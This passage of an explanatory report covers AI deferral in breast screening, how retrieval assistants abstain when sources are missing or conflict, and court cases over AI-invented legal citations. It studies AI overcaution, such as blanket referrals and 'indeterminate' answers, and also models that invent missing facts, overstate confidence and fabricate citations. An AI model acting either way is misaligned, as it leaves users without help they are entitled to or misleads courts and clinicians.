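1. The hospital collects past cases. For each one it needs the AI's score, the doctors' decision and the eventual diagnosis, but not the image.
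2. CoDoC estimates how often the AI and the doctors were right at each level of the score.
3. It chooses the range of scores in which to defer to the doctors, taking their workload into account.
4. For a new patient, it looks up the AI's score. If the score is in that range, doctors decide. Otherwise the AI's decision stands.

Suppose that for middling scores the AI was right in 70% of past cases and the doctors in 85%, while for very low scores the AI was right in 99.5% and the doctors in 99%. CoDoC would send the cases with middling scores to doctors and let the AI clear those with very low scores. It uses the risk score to determine whether the AI or the doctors make fewer errors at that score, the comparison Madras and colleagues had called for.

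CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% compared with double reading in a UK screening programme, with the same rate of missed cancers, and cut clinicians' workload by 66%. These figures come from replaying past cases, in what Google DeepMind (2023) called a "hypothetical medical setting", so they can't show how doctors would behave once the AI was deciding some cases alone.

Later work has added a third choice. The system in *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) can decide alone, defer to a person, or defer and show that person the AI's guidance. On medical images with human annotations, it did better than people alone, AI alone, people who always had the guidance, and a system with only the first two choices. A related system in *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (Strong and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to give the clinician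 the main reasons for and against a diagnosis when it defers. Neither system has had a test comparable to MASAI, which used a much simpler rule.

### What moving the threshold costs

The figures from Lång and colleagues also allow a rough estimate of what would happen if no doctor read the lowest-scoring images. At that stage, the AI group included 39,996 women, and readers had found 244 cancers.

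| Scores a doctor reads | Images no doctor reads | Cancers lost, of the 244 found |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0 | 0 |
| 2 to 10 | 8,381 (21%) | 1 |
| 8 to 10 | 30,464 (76%) | 6 |
| 9 and 10 | 33,603 (84%) | 13 |
| 10 only | 36,815 (92%) | 36 |

Radiologists need about 140 readings to find one cancer among images with a score of 9, about 450 for a score of 8, and about 5,000 for scores of 1 to 7. At 50 images an hour, the speed Lång and colleagues assume, each cancer found takes about three hours, nine hours and 100 hours of a radiologist's time, respectively. A screening programme has to decide whether it would find more cancers by using those 100 hours elsewhere, such as on shortening the wait for biopsies.

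The table may understate the number of cancers in low-scoring images, because readers could see the scores and may have looked less carefully at those images. Some women also reported symptoms such as a lump, and these accounted for about a quarter of the recalls among scores of 1 to 9. A programme that let AI clear these images would still need a doctor to see women with symptoms.

The table also can't show whether 10 was the right threshold for a second reader, because it leaves out cancers that a single reader missed. Judging the threshold requires the number of interval cancers at each score. In an earlier study, Lång, Hofvind and colleagues (2021), *Can artificial intelligence reduce the interval cancer rate in mammography screening?*, ran an AI system on the previous mammograms of 429 women with interval cancers. Only 143 had a score of 10. Some of the other cancers may not have been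 visible yet, but a lower score doesn't rule cancer out.

A programme should therefore set its threshold from its own outcomes, even if the supplier has calibrated the scores. Transpara's calibration was meant to put about a tenth of women at each score. In the interim data, 21% scored 1 and 7% scored 10, so fewer women than expected qualified for a second reader.

### When withholding doubtful decisions helps

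A threshold works only if the score puts cases in roughly the right order. *The Confidence Gate Theorem* (Doku, 2026) gives the exact condition for a system that acts only when its confidence is above a threshold. Raising the threshold never makes the remaining decisions less accurate if, and only if, the decisions in any band just below a cut-off are no more accurate, on average, than all those above it. A band that breaks this condition is an inversion zone.

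The proof rests on a weighted average. If w is the share of decisions the system keeps after raising the threshold, then:

**accuracy before = w × accuracy of those kept + (1 − w) × accuracy of those withheld**

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions. It is right on 95% of the 800 it is most confident about and 85% of the other 200, so its overall accuracy is 93%. Withholding the 200 raises accuracy to 95%. But if it is right on 98% of those 200, its overall accuracy is 95.6%, and withholding them lowers it to 95%.

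Doku acknowledges that this amounts to requiring that confidence "means what it should". The experiments are more useful because they suggest when it does. One experiment predicted film ratings and based confidence on how many past ratings the system had. For new users, the typical error fell steadily from 1.057 to 1.012 rating points as the system withheld the least confident quarter of its predictions. The uncertainty here came from missing data, which the number of past ratings measured well.

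When the system had to predict later ratings from earlier ones, the error was 1.027 with nothing withheld. Withholding 10% reduced it to 1.021, but withholding 25% raised it to 1.035. A long record of old ratings doesn't show that someone's taste has changed. Resetting the thresholds on recent data didn't help, because it moved the cut-off without correcting the order. Disagreement among five versions of the model was a better signal. Using it reduced the error from 1.024 to 1.001, with one small reversal along the way.

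Doku also tested a system that assigned 10,000 hospital patients to care pathways. Accuracy rose from 23% in the lowest confidence band to 94% in the highest, never falling from one band to the next. But only 3% of cases had confidence above 0.8, so a hospital that automated those would still need staff to handle the other 97%.

All these tests used stored data, and the evidence of failure comes mainly from the film ratings. The theorem also covers only the decisions the system keeps, not how well someone else makes the rest.

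In MASAI's interim data, cancer detection rose with the score, as it should, from two per 1,000 women at a score of 8 to seven at 9 and 72 at 10. Each score from 1 to 7 had at most one cancer, so these data can't show whether a 6 is riskier than a 3. A programme would need many more cases to justify letting AI clear scores of 1 to 3 but no higher.

### New equipment, influenced readers and lost skills

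MASAI used one make of mammography machine and one version of one AI system. Radiologists at a single unit, most of them experienced, read all the images, and the researchers didn't record ethnicity. Doku's thresholds failed under the kind of change that a new scanner brings to a clinic. Adjusting the cut-off may not be enough if the AI's scores rank the mammograms in the wrong order.

Lång and colleagues expect differences in technology to matter less than differences between radiologists. They plan to store the trial's mammograms so that researchers can run updated AI on them and compare the results with known outcomes. This would catch a bad software update but not a problem with a new scanner. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* cites two encouraging studies from elsewhere, both without random assignment, in which AI support increased detection by 17% and 18%.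 A clinic with different equipment should still test the AI on its own past images and keep two readers for every woman until it has the results.

Another objection is that the score influences the reader. In the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong AI suggestions sharply reduced radiologists' accuracy on mammograms. MASAI's researchers wanted some influence, because they expected readers to raise fewer false alarms on low-risk images and miss fewer cancers on high-risk ones. Hernström and colleagues report that readers recalled only 38.9% of the women in the flagged top 1%, despite the instruction to recall them unless the finding was obviously false, so readers did not simply follow the AI's alarms. The greater danger is that a reader relaxes after seeing a score of 2, which can't be judged from how readers handled false alarms. Cancers missed this way would later appear as interval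 cancers, and the overall rate of those was no higher than with two unaided readers. Lång and colleagues warn that reliance on the AI could still grow as readers come to trust it.

Some programmes hide the AI's opinion instead. In the UK study in *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*, the usual readers couldn't see it. If they cleared a woman whom the AI would have recalled, senior readers looked again with the suspicious areas marked. This keeps the first opinions independent, but it adds readings. Hiding the score would be difficult with MASAI's routing, because single and double readings were in separate worklists, and a reader could tell that any case in the single-reading list had a score below 10.

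The evidence is weakest on whether radiologists lose skill. MASAI randomly assigned women, not radiologists. Before each session, the radiologist rolled a die to decide which group's images to read, so all the radiologists kept practising without AI in about half their sessions. They would lose that practice if a programme used AI for every woman. Detection may improve as radiologists gain experience with the AI, since the increase in cancers found was 20% in the interim analysis and 29% in the full trial. Hernström and colleagues suggest a learning curve as one explanation, but the difference could also be due to chance.

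New radiologists may be affected more. MASAI allowed only readers with more than two years' experience to read alone, and single readings made up most of the work. The UK centre normally pairs inexperienced readers with experienced ones, which is harder to do when most images have one reader. A programme could reserve some sessions for paired reading without AI and use them to compare each radiologist's unaided detection rate from year to year. Because there are only about five cancers per 1,000 women, it would need several thousand readings per radiologist to notice even a large decline.

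## When retrieved sources are missing or disagree

Every case in MASAI came with the images that the AI needed. An evidence assistant has to find its evidence first. It may find nothing relevant, too little to settle the question, or two documents that contradict each other. It may also find the right document and misread it. Suppose a nurse asks for a child's dose of a drug:

| Problem | What happened | What the assistant should do | Who can settle it |
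|---|---|---|---|
| Missing | No retrieved passage mentions the drug | Search again in other words, then abstain and list what it searched | Someone who can find the document |
| Insufficient | The guideline gives 5 mg per kg, but the record has no weight | Ask for the weight | The nurse |
| Conflicting | Two guidelines give different doses | Work out why they differ, and show both if the reason is unclear | Sometimes a fixed rule, sometimes a doctor |
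| Misread | The guideline gives 5 mg and the answer gives 50 mg | Compare each claim with its source before displaying it | Anyone who reads the passage carefully |

A nurse can't tell from a confidence figure alone which of these has happened. If the screen shows only "60% confident", she won't know whether to weigh the child, call a doctor or reread the guideline. A high figure can mislead her more. If the search returns only a withdrawn guideline that states the dose clearly, the screen may show "95% confident" for an answer that matches the guideline but is wrong. A rule that sends every answer below 80% to a doctor would miss this case, and it would also send the doctor cases where the nurse only needs to weigh the child.

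### Checking whether the sources are sufficient

In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for a way to tell whether an error came from a poor search or from misreading the retrieved text. They call the text sufficient if it supports a plausible answer. For the question "What country does Ali live in?", a text saying only that Ali lives in Paris is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. The text becomes sufficient if it adds that he took the train from Paris to Marseille.

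Software can run this test before anyone acts, because the test doesn't require knowing the right answer. But it doesn't check whether the text is true, so a withdrawn guideline can pass. The test also counts contradictory text as insufficient, so a failure doesn't show whether the assistant should look for more documents or resolve a disagreement.

For 115 deliberately difficult pairs of questions and texts, the researchers labelled each text sufficient or insufficient by hand, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the same label in 93% of cases. The published rates imply that it mislabelled four of the 53 insufficient texts and four of the 62 sufficient ones.

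They then sorted questions from three standard test sets. In one set, where each question requires combining two to four facts, 55.4% of the questions came with insufficient text. Across the three sets, leading models of 2024 still answered 35% to 62% of such questions correctly. When the models didn't answer correctly, they tended to give a wrong answer more often than they abstained, especially when a question required several facts. The correct answers are partly explained by the fact that incomplete text can still help a model.

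A rule to abstain whenever the text is insufficient would therefore discard many correct answers. Joren and colleagues instead trained a small model to decide when to abstain, using both the sufficiency label and the answering model's confidence. This raised the share of correct answers by 2% to 10% among the questions that Gemini, GPT and Gemma models answered.

For the decisions in this report's earlier cases, the stricter rule may still be better. If no retrieved source supports an answer, a reviewer has nothing to check it against and a lender can't use it to explain a refusal, even if the answer is right. A model that fills a gap from memory may also invent a source, and lawyers have cited such sources in court.

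### Why models answer anyway

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions, including more than 35,000 that a model shouldn't answer definitively. Some have no known answer, rest on a false premise or depend on personal opinion. Others concern events after the model's training, lack a necessary detail or leave the user's intent unclear. In one, a dog's owner says the vet prescribed 5 mg of prednisone per kg and asks how much to give, but doesn't state the dog's weight. A model could abstain by refusing to answer, expressing uncertainty or pointing out the missing weight.

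Models abstained almost perfectly on one set of questions with no known answer, but on MediQ, a medical set, they almost never abstained when they should have. Average abstention barely changed with model size across Llama models from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters.

Training models to reason made abstention worse, with an average drop of 24% in two reasoning models compared with the ordinary models they came from. Abstention fell even on mathematics and science questions. Allowing more reasoning usually raised accuracy on answerable questions but lowered abstention further. The models often made up the missing information, or expressed doubt in their reasoning and then gave a definite answer. In a separate series of models released at successive stages of training, the stage that rewards verifiably correct answers also reduced abstention. This makes sense if abstaining earns no reward,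 because a guess sometimes will.

Kirichenko and colleagues found that a carefully written instruction made models abstain more often, but they think it doesn't fix an underlying inability to reason about uncertainty. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports, more hopefully, that reasoning models contain information about whether a problem is solvable but fail to express it in their answers, and it proposes a method that improves abstention. The doubts that models expressed in their reasoning in *AbstentionBench* fit this second explanation better. If it is right, software that checks the reasoning as well as the final answer could catch some cases where a model should have abstained but didn't.

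*AbstentionBench* tested models from 2024 and early 2025 and scored them with an AI judge that was 88% accurate, so its results are a poor guide to how often a current model abstains. In the clinical audits by Chatrath and colleagues, models from 2026 often made the opposite mistake, returning "indeterminate" when the record supported an answer. A hospital should test for both errors on its own questions. It can make an answerable question unanswerable by removing the record needed to answer it, which is roughly how Kirichenko and colleagues built three of their test sets.

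### Missing documents and failed searches

*MAM-AI* (Ren, 2026) describes an assistant for nurse-midwives in Zanzibar that runs offline on an Android device. It searches 63,650 passages from 87 guideline documents, passes the three closest matches to a small language model, and displays an answer with citations. The prototype has not been tested in the field, and AI models rather than clinicians scored its answers.

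One cheap way to detect a missing document is to use the search's similarity score, which measures how closely a passage matches the question. If every score is low, the assistant could abstain. Ren tested this on 6,228 pairs of questions and passages that another AI model had graded for relevance. A relevant passage scored higher than an irrelevant one 72% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. The table shows what happened when Ren kept only passages above a given score:

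| Minimum similarity score | Passages kept | Share of kept passages with a complete, specific answer | Share of all such passages kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 70% | 26% | 90% |
| 0.55 | 36% | 35% | 63% |
| 0.60 | 11% | 41% | 24% |

The strictest cut-off discarded three quarters of the most useful passages, and most of the passages it kept weren't full answers. In a smaller test with an earlier model, the score predicted no better than chance whether the retrieved passages would improve the answer.

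Ren concludes that none of the signals tried, including a check on the answer itself, could separate answerable from unanswerable questions. The detailed results cover only the similarity scores, so the evidence against the other signals is much weaker. Ren expects that a usable signal would have to come from the language model's confidence or the consistency of its answers, but the project hasn't built either signal.

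Similarity is a weak signal because a passage can match the topic without answering the question. Ren gives an example of two questions about the same pregnant patient, one describing "severe nausea" and the other using the medical term, hyperemesis gravidarum. The plain wording retrieved a section on treatment, and the answer named several drugs. The medical term missed that section, although it was in the library, and retrieved a definition, a general passage on management and a student exercise. The resulting answer said only that "an antiemetic will be given".

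The assistant's search often missed relevant passages that were in its library. Ren pooled the results of seven search methods and found at least one relevant passage for 96.5% of a set of Kenyan clinical questions, and a complete and specific one for 89.4%. But the three passages that the assistant retrieved averaged only 2.13 out of 6 for relevance. An assistant should therefore try other wording before it reports that its library has no answer. The check by Joren and colleagues may also work better than a similarity score because it uses a model to read the passages, but the large model they used can't run offline on a phone in Zanzibar.

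### When two guidelines give different doses

A doctor asks for the daily dose of a drug, and the assistant retrieves two guidelines, one recommending 500 mg and the other 750 mg. The right next step depends on why the guidelines differ.

If the 500 mg figure comes from a 2015 edition that the same medical body replaced in 2024, the assistant should use the 2024 edition and mention the change. A later date alone doesn't show that a document replaces an older one, since the newer document might cover only patients with kidney disease and leave the older advice in force for everyone else.

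Both guidelines may be current but apply in different countries. They may disagree because the drug comes in different tablet sizes in each country. The assistant should use the guideline for the country where the patient receives treatment. A hospital can set the country once for all its patients.

Two current guidelines for the same patients in the same country may recommend different doses because their expert committees weighed the same trials differently. The assistant can't choose between them by date or place, so it should show both recommendations with the committees' reasons, and a doctor should decide.

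Only the disagreement between experts clearly calls for expert judgement. The hospital can write rules for the other two in advance, as long as its library records each document's date, issuing body and country, and whether a later edition has replaced it. MAM-AI labels each passage with the document's name, a page number and an identifier, which let a nurse trace the passage but don't show whether it is still in force. When an assistant can't establish why two sources differ, it should escalate the case as though experts disagreed.

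In a real library, Ren found 16 cases in which two retrieved passages gave conflicting advice on the same question. The cases came from an audit of answers that seemed to depart from their sources, so the library probably contains others. One World Health Organization (WHO) document puts the start of active labour at 4 cm of dilatation, while another puts it at 5 cm. A field handbook advises repeating the dose of certain emergency contraceptive pills if a woman vomits within three hours of taking them, while the WHO sets the limit at two hours. Ren doesn't say why the sources differ and leaves it to clinicians to judge whether the differences matter.

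Many of these conflicts would make no difference to a particular patient. The two sources disagree only if the woman vomited between two and three hours after taking the dose. At one hour both recommend repeating it, and at four hours neither does. An assistant that knows when she vomited can compare the recommendations for her case and escalate only if they differ. This would spare the doctor many cases, but it depends on the assistant reading both passages correctly.

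Detecting the conflict also depends on the search finding both editions. If the search returns only the 2015 guideline, neither the assistant nor the reviewer sees a conflict. Removing replaced editions from the library is therefore a better safeguard than relying on detecting the conflict each time.

### Misreading a good source

Ren measured misreading separately by giving models passages that already contained good answers to 2,989 questions. With MAM-AI's prompt, its small model contradicted the passages in 44 answers and added unsupported medical claims in 55, a combined rate of 3.3%. The rate was 6.5% for another model of similar size. For a model roughly 100 times larger, it was 3.7% with the same prompt and 1.0% with a more structured one. The software that flagged suspicious answers missed some, so the true rates are higher.

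Some apparent misreadings came from the conflicts described above. The model had followed one passage, and the checker marked it wrong because the other passage disagreed. A checker should therefore compare each claim with every retrieved passage and report a contradiction between passages as a problem with the sources.

People can check for misreadings quickly because the evidence is already on the screen. Suppose, for illustration, that a nurse spends $2 worth of time comparing a dose with the cited passage and catches 90% of misreadings. If 3.3% of doses are misread, the check is worthwhile when an uncaught misreading would cost more than about $67. The nurse needs enough time to read the passage, but not the authority to change the treatment.

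### Three ways to measure confidence

Developers have three main ways to measure how confident a language model is in an answer:

| Method | How it works | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | Ask the model for a percentage | Models often overstate it |
| Token probability | Read the probabilities that the model assigns to possible next words | Requires access that some providers don't give |
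| Agreement | Ask the same question several times and count matching answers | Costs more, and a model can repeat the same mistake |

A raw token probability partly reflects the choice of words, since a model may be sure of the dose but not of how to phrase it. One solution is to show the model its own answer, ask whether it is correct, and compare the probabilities of "yes" and "no":

**confidence = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))**

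If the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.60 and "no" 0.20, the confidence is 0.60 / 0.80, or 75%.

In the 2026 audits by Chatrath and colleagues, models' stated confidence was still far above their accuracy. In an older study cited by Kirichenko and colleagues, token probabilities were better calibrated in larger models, given the right prompt. Whether a model's repeated answers agree depends on what causes its errors. If it is guessing, its answers will vary, but if it keeps reading the same outdated guideline, it may give the same wrong dose every time.

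A deployer can correct any of these figures against past questions with known answers, but the correction holds only for similar questions and documents. Averaging cases where a source is missing with cases where it is misread can give a figure that is right overall but wrong for each kind of case. AVA, an assistant for policy researchers at the World Bank and elsewhere, uses two scores instead. *Learning from AVA* (Karnatak, Chatila and colleagues, 2026) explains that one measures the share of claims that the documents directly support, and the other measures how far independent sources agree. If either is too low, AVA abstains. Keeping the scores separate is sensible, and an assistant could also ask for more evidence when support is low and show both sources when agreement is low.

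### Passing doubtful questions to a larger model

A system can send a doubtful question to a larger, more expensive model before turning to a person. Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025) built such a cascade in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*. A small model answers first, and the system estimates the chance that the answer is right. If that chance is too low, the large model answers instead. If the estimate is too uncertain at either stage, the question goes to a human expert.

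Tests of the cascade used school science and medical exam questions, mainly with two Llama models of 1 billion and 8 billion parameters. They covered stated confidence and the yes-or-no probability, each from a single attempt and as an average over five, and used 100 questions with known answers to correct the results. The tests measured success by the accuracy gained per unit of extra computing, compared with sending every question to the large model.

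When the large model checked the small model's answers using the yes-or-no probability, the gain per unit was 118% higher on the easier science questions and 38% higher on the harder ones. On the two medical sets, it was 6% higher and 4% lower, both within the margin of error. Averaging over five attempts didn't reliably help. When the small model checked its own answers, the cascade showed no clear benefit on any of the four sets.

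In a second experiment, the cascade adjusted its thresholds as it ran. It did better overall than either model alone on three of the datasets but showed no clear advantage on MedQA, a set of questions from US medical board exams. Fanconi and van der Schaar suspect that poor confidence estimates were the cause. A cascade saves money only if it can identify the small model's wrong answers, and it mostly failed to do so on MedQA.

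The expert in this experiment was simulated and always right, so q in the cost rule was zero for every question that reached a person. The routing rule also has a gap, because after the large model answers, the system checks how uncertain the confidence estimate is but not how high it is. If past results firmly establish that a certain kind of answer is right 40% of the time, the system can return such an answer without asking a person. A hospital that copied the design should add a minimum confidence for the large model.

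These were small models answering multiple-choice questions, and stronger ones may do better. But a larger model mainly helps with misreading. It can't supply a child's weight that nobody recorded, and if it fills in a missing guideline from memory, the doctor has no source to check.

### Declining without a confidence score

Some systems can avoid the problem by limiting what users can ask. Wu (2026) calls this structural abstention in *Never the Number*. A language model helps turn a manager's request into one of a fixed set of questions, such as how many beds were free on a ward last night. The manager confirms the question, and ordinary software then looks up the number. The system declines any request that doesn't match a question in the set. It doesn't need a confidence score because the language model never produces the number.

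Wu bases the design on a system built at Apple between 2021 and 2024 but publishes no performance figures. A manager could also confirm the wrong question without noticing, and the database could be out of date. The approach suits account balances and stock levels much better than medical advice, where nobody can list all the questions in advance. A hospital could still use it for parts of a case, such as looking up a patient's weight or latest kidney test.

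### How people respond to "I don't know"

When AVA can't support an answer, it responds "I don't know", gives a brief reason and suggests other ways to ask. Karnatak and colleagues followed its use from May to August 2025. At first, AVA had about 50 World Bank reports and declined 40% to 70% of queries. After the library grew to more than 4,000 reports in July, it declined fewer than 10%. A high abstention rate can therefore mean the library needs more documents. A human reviewer with the same 50 reports would have had the same difficulty answering the queries.

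Most interviewees welcomed AVA's refusals. One called "I don't know" half of the answer, and others took it as a sign that AVA didn't make things up. But one user said they would switch to Google if AVA kept refusing, and another found the wording rude. Several wanted help narrowing the question or a pointer to another source.

The interviewees may have liked AVA more than most users did, since 73% of users tried it in only one session. The interviews also can't show whether AVA declined the right questions. In the study's randomised comparison, access to AVA did not significantly change the time people reported saving.

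In MAM-AI, too much caution made the assistant less helpful. With its original prompt, it responded to 33% of 312 Kenyan cases by telling the nurse to refer the patient to a doctor, without saying what to do first. A new prompt reduced this to 3% and doubled the share of key facts included in the answers, from 14% to 28%, but the share of potentially harmful answers rose from 13% to 16%. That is about 92 fewer unhelpful referrals and nine more potentially harmful answers. Whether the new prompt is better depends on how serious the additional potential harms are and whether the nurse can reach a doctor. In an emergency, advising immediate first aid and an urgent referral is safer than guessing a dose or simply refusing to answer.

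One AVA user described rewording a question until it produced an answer. Rewording can be useful, as the nausea example shows, but it also gives the assistant more chances to be wrong. If a question has no answer in the library and each attempt has a 5% chance of producing a false one, ten independent attempts have about a 40% chance of producing at least one. The assistant should record the refusals and show them beside the eventual answer, so that a reviewer knows how many attempts it took.

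## Court filings with invented citations: the lawyer's duty to check

Invented sources are especially harmful in courts that follow precedent, where lawyers argue by citing earlier decisions. Judges hold the lawyer who files a document responsible for its citations, whatever tool the lawyer used to find them. From 1 January 2027, a California statute will also require lawyers to verify every citation personally.

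### Mata and Ayinde

The first well-known case was Mata v. Avianca, a personal injury claim against an airline in New York. The claimant's lawyers had a limited research subscription, so they used ChatGPT to look for federal decisions. *AI Hallucination Cases*, the lawyer Damien Charlotin's public database of such rulings, lists at least six decisions they cited that did not exist. When the court and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the claimant's lawyers filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. In June 2023 the judge ordered the two lawyers and their firm to pay $5,000 and to write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion. He found that they had acted in bad faith because they avoided learning the truth and misled the court after others raised the problem.

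In England, lawyers for Frederick Ayinde cited five fictitious cases in a claim against the London Borough of Haringey. New Law Journal's *Judge highlights perils of fake cases* (2025) reports that his solicitors called these "minor citation errors". The judge couldn't establish whether AI had invented the cases, but he still ordered the legal team to pay wasted costs and referred them to their regulators.

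Two senior judges then considered the case together with another in which a lawyer had cited fictitious cases. They decided in the High Court of Justice's *Ayinde v London Borough of Haringey* (2025), handed down on 6 June, that neither lawyer should face contempt proceedings. They invited the Bar Council and the Law Society, which represent barristers and solicitors, to consider urgently what more they should do. They also told heads of chambers and law firm partners to take "practical and effective measures" so that everyone understands their duties when using AI, according to New Law Journal's *Hazards of gen AI & fictitious cases* (2025). In future hearings of this kind, the court will ask whether those leaders did so.

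GSMinfo's *У британських судах знайшли десятки справ із вигаданими ШІ законами* (2026), relaying an investigation by The Guardian, reports at least 25 cases involving material invented by AI in England and Wales in 2026. In one, an acting senior prosecutor cited a fictitious precedent.

In Lnu v. Blanche (2026), a US federal appeals court sanctioned lawyers who had filed briefs citing nonexistent cases, denied using AI and blamed typing errors. WilmerHale's *California Adopts Law To Impose New Guardrails On Attorneys And Arbitrators* (2026) explains that the court punished them for breaching duties that apply whether or not a lawyer uses AI to prepare a document. Each lawyer had to pay $2,500 and was barred from practising before that court for six months. The judges wrote that a prompt admission might have earned a lighter penalty.

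### How many cases there are

Charlotin's database listed 2,184 cases worldwide on 10 October 2026, according to the legal data company Vaquill AI (2026). Of the 1,492 in the United States, 885 involved people representing themselves and 587 involved lawyers.

The database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party relied on material an AI had invented, and a few in which the use of AI was unconfirmed. Not every entry means that the court punished someone. Only 116 of the 587 US entries involving lawyers record a professional sanction. The database also can't show how common the problem is, because nobody knows how many filings used AI or how many false citations went unnoticed.

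US database entries involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026. But worldwide cases fell in both the second and third quarters of 2026, according to research reported in *Scholar Warns AI Pitfalls Can Go Beyond Hallucinations* (Keckley, 2026, Law360). Lawyers may be checking more carefully, or judges may be writing about the problem less often now that it is familiar. Recent quarters may also look low because some decisions reach the database late.

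Large firms make these mistakes too. In April 2026 the Wall Street firm Sullivan & Cromwell apologised to a federal judge for about three dozen errors in its filings, some of them reportedly invented passages attributed to real cases. The firm described some of the other errors as clerical, according to Blaze News' *Thousands of lawyers caught using AI* (2026), which cites The New York Times. A firm of that size can afford the research subscriptions that the lawyers in Mata lacked, but access to the real decisions helps only if someone reads them.

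### California's SB 574

Governor Newsom signed SB 574 on 30 September 2026. Its main provisions, in the text reproduced by GovBuddy's *SB 574* (2026), are:

- **Delegation:** "An attorney shall not delegate the practice of law to generative artificial intelligence."
- **Citations:** No court filing may contain a citation that "an attorney responsible for submitting the pleading has not personally verified".
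- **Disclosure:** A lawyer who uses generative AI must disclose this "to the court for all documents submitted to the court".
- **Arbitrators:** An arbitrator may not delegate "any part of their decisionmaking process" to a generative AI tool.

The citation rule requires lawyers to review every citation before filing, even those from a colleague, an old brief or a textbook. Another lawyer or a paralegal can still do the research, but Mondaq's *California Enacts Rules Governing Lawyers’ Use Of Generative AI* (2026) interprets "personally" in the rule to mean that the responsible lawyer can't rely solely on someone else's check.

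The statute doesn't define "verified". The successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 574* (2026) show that earlier versions of the bill required a lawyer to have "personally read and verified" each citation, and that legislators later removed "read". A lawyer could now argue that reading the relevant pages of a long opinion is enough, but would find it much harder to argue that they had verified a case without reading any of it.

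A court can sanction a lawyer who breaks the citation rule, though the lawyer usually has 21 days to withdraw or correct the filing first. The firm shares responsibility unless the circumstances are exceptional, so partners have a reason to check that lawyers verify their citations. Clients can't be ordered to pay for their lawyer's false citations.

The ban on delegation is less clear. Before the bill passed, Artificial Lawyer's *California SB 574* (2026) objected that it was sweeping and left "delegate" undefined, and the final text still doesn't define the word. The ban probably means that AI may research and draft, but a lawyer must make the legal judgments. Under that reading, a lawyer who corrects an AI's draft contract would comply, but one who approves hundreds of AI-written contracts in batches, as Cigna's doctors signed denials, probably would not. Firms whose work falls between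 these examples will have to wait for a court ruling.

The disclosure rule also prescribes no form or content, as Dechert's *Scrutiny Of AI At The Bar* (2026) notes. Read literally, the rule covers a brief in which AI only tidied the grammar. If nearly every filing carries the same notice, the notice won't help a judge decide which filings need a closer look.

The statute protects the parties' right to a human decision in arbitration, where a private arbitrator decides the dispute instead of a judge. An arbitrator who relies on AI-generated information from outside the case record must tell the parties beforehand and, where practical, let them comment. It is unclear whether an AI summary of the evidence counts as "part" of the decision, since a summary that omits a key letter can change the result.

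An earlier version of the bill included a similar rule for judges, requiring them to disclose the use of AI in researching or drafting their rulings, but legislators removed it. The final statute only requires the state's Judicial Council to revisit its standard on AI, even though some of the false citations on record come from judges' own orders.

### ABA Formal Opinion 512

The American Bar Association, a national lawyers' organisation, published Formal Opinion 512 on generative AI (GAI) in 2024. The opinion is advice on professional ethics and doesn't bind courts. It states that the amount of checking "will necessarily depend on the GAI tool and the specific task", and sets no numerical standard. It also states that managers must set clear policies on how their firm may use AI.

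This approach resembles the cost rule. A lawyer might check a few entries in an AI's index of 500 emails but every line of a contract. SB 574 is similarly flexible about most AI output, requiring "reasonable steps" to verify accuracy. It removes the lawyer's discretion only for citations in court filings. A fixed rule makes sense there because a false citation harms the opposing party and the court, and a lawyer deciding how much to check might not consider that harm.

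### Why retrieval doesn't remove the duty

Legal research companies have promoted retrieval as a cure for invented cases. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues at Stanford, 2024), a preregistered study, found that tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters hallucinated on 17% to 33% of queries. The study tested 2024 products, so its figures can't be used to estimate the error rates of current ones.

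The study's definition of a hallucination is still useful because it covers both false statements of law and statements that cite a real source that doesn't support them. The second error is harder to notice because the link opens a real decision. Retrieval makes a tool less likely to invent a case, but the model can still misread the case it retrieved.

Court filings have contained both invented citations and real ones that were misused. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that a public tracker listed 2,203 matters in October 2026, and that in 933 of them (42%) someone had cited a real authority for a claim it didn't support. In April 2026 a lawyer in United States v. Farris admitted using CoCounsel, a Westlaw tool, and the appeals court warned that the risk remains even with tools from trusted legal publishers.

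Newer models still invent citations. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026), in *Who Checks the Citations?*, gave 92 legal drafting requests to eight generations of the free version of ChatGPT and checked more than 8,000 citations. About 25% were false for early models, 1.23% for the best version of GPT-4o in 2024, and 6.57% for GPT-5.1 in late 2025. They counted a citation as false only if the case didn't exist or had the wrong name, so the full error rates are higher. Later models may do better, but a lawyer can't assume so, because the rate rose after 2024.

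Even a low rate of false citations adds up over a whole brief. If each of 20 citations has a 1.23% chance of being false, independently of the others, the chance of at least one false citation is 22%. At 6.57% per citation, that chance is 74%.

Demir tested what language models do when the correct holding, the legal point a case decided, isn't offered as an option. In each test passage, a court cited a case and summarised its holding. Demir removed the summary and asked models to choose it from five options. In 1,670 of the 5,314 passages, Demir also replaced the correct option with a holding from another case, so the right answer was "none of these". Six models chose a wrong holding in 38% to 86% of those passages.

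Jev, a different kind of model that returns a probability for each option instead of writing text, did so in 30%. But it also answered "none" in 26% of the passages that did have a correct option, compared with fewer than 8% for the language models. Accepting the most accurate language model's answer only when a second model agreed halved its wrong citations. The answers on which the two models disagreed would go to a person.

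The models in this test had only the passage that cited the case, and the language models ran at low reasoning settings. A research tool that opens the case could do better, so the results are most relevant to a tool whose search has failed.

### Checking one citation

In a federal defamation case in Pennsylvania, a defendant's lawyer cited Blackwell v. Eskin, a 2007 state court decision, and said it required a claimant to show the precise content and origin of a defamatory statement. Liu and colleagues use this citation as an example of misrepresentation. A lawyer checking it before filing would need to answer four questions.

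A lawyer can check whether Blackwell v. Eskin exists by looking up its citation, 916 A.2d 1123, in a database. The citation refers to page 1123 in volume 916 of a published series of decisions. The lookup can confirm that the case starts on that page and that the court and year match. This catches both invented cases and real citations attached to the wrong name.

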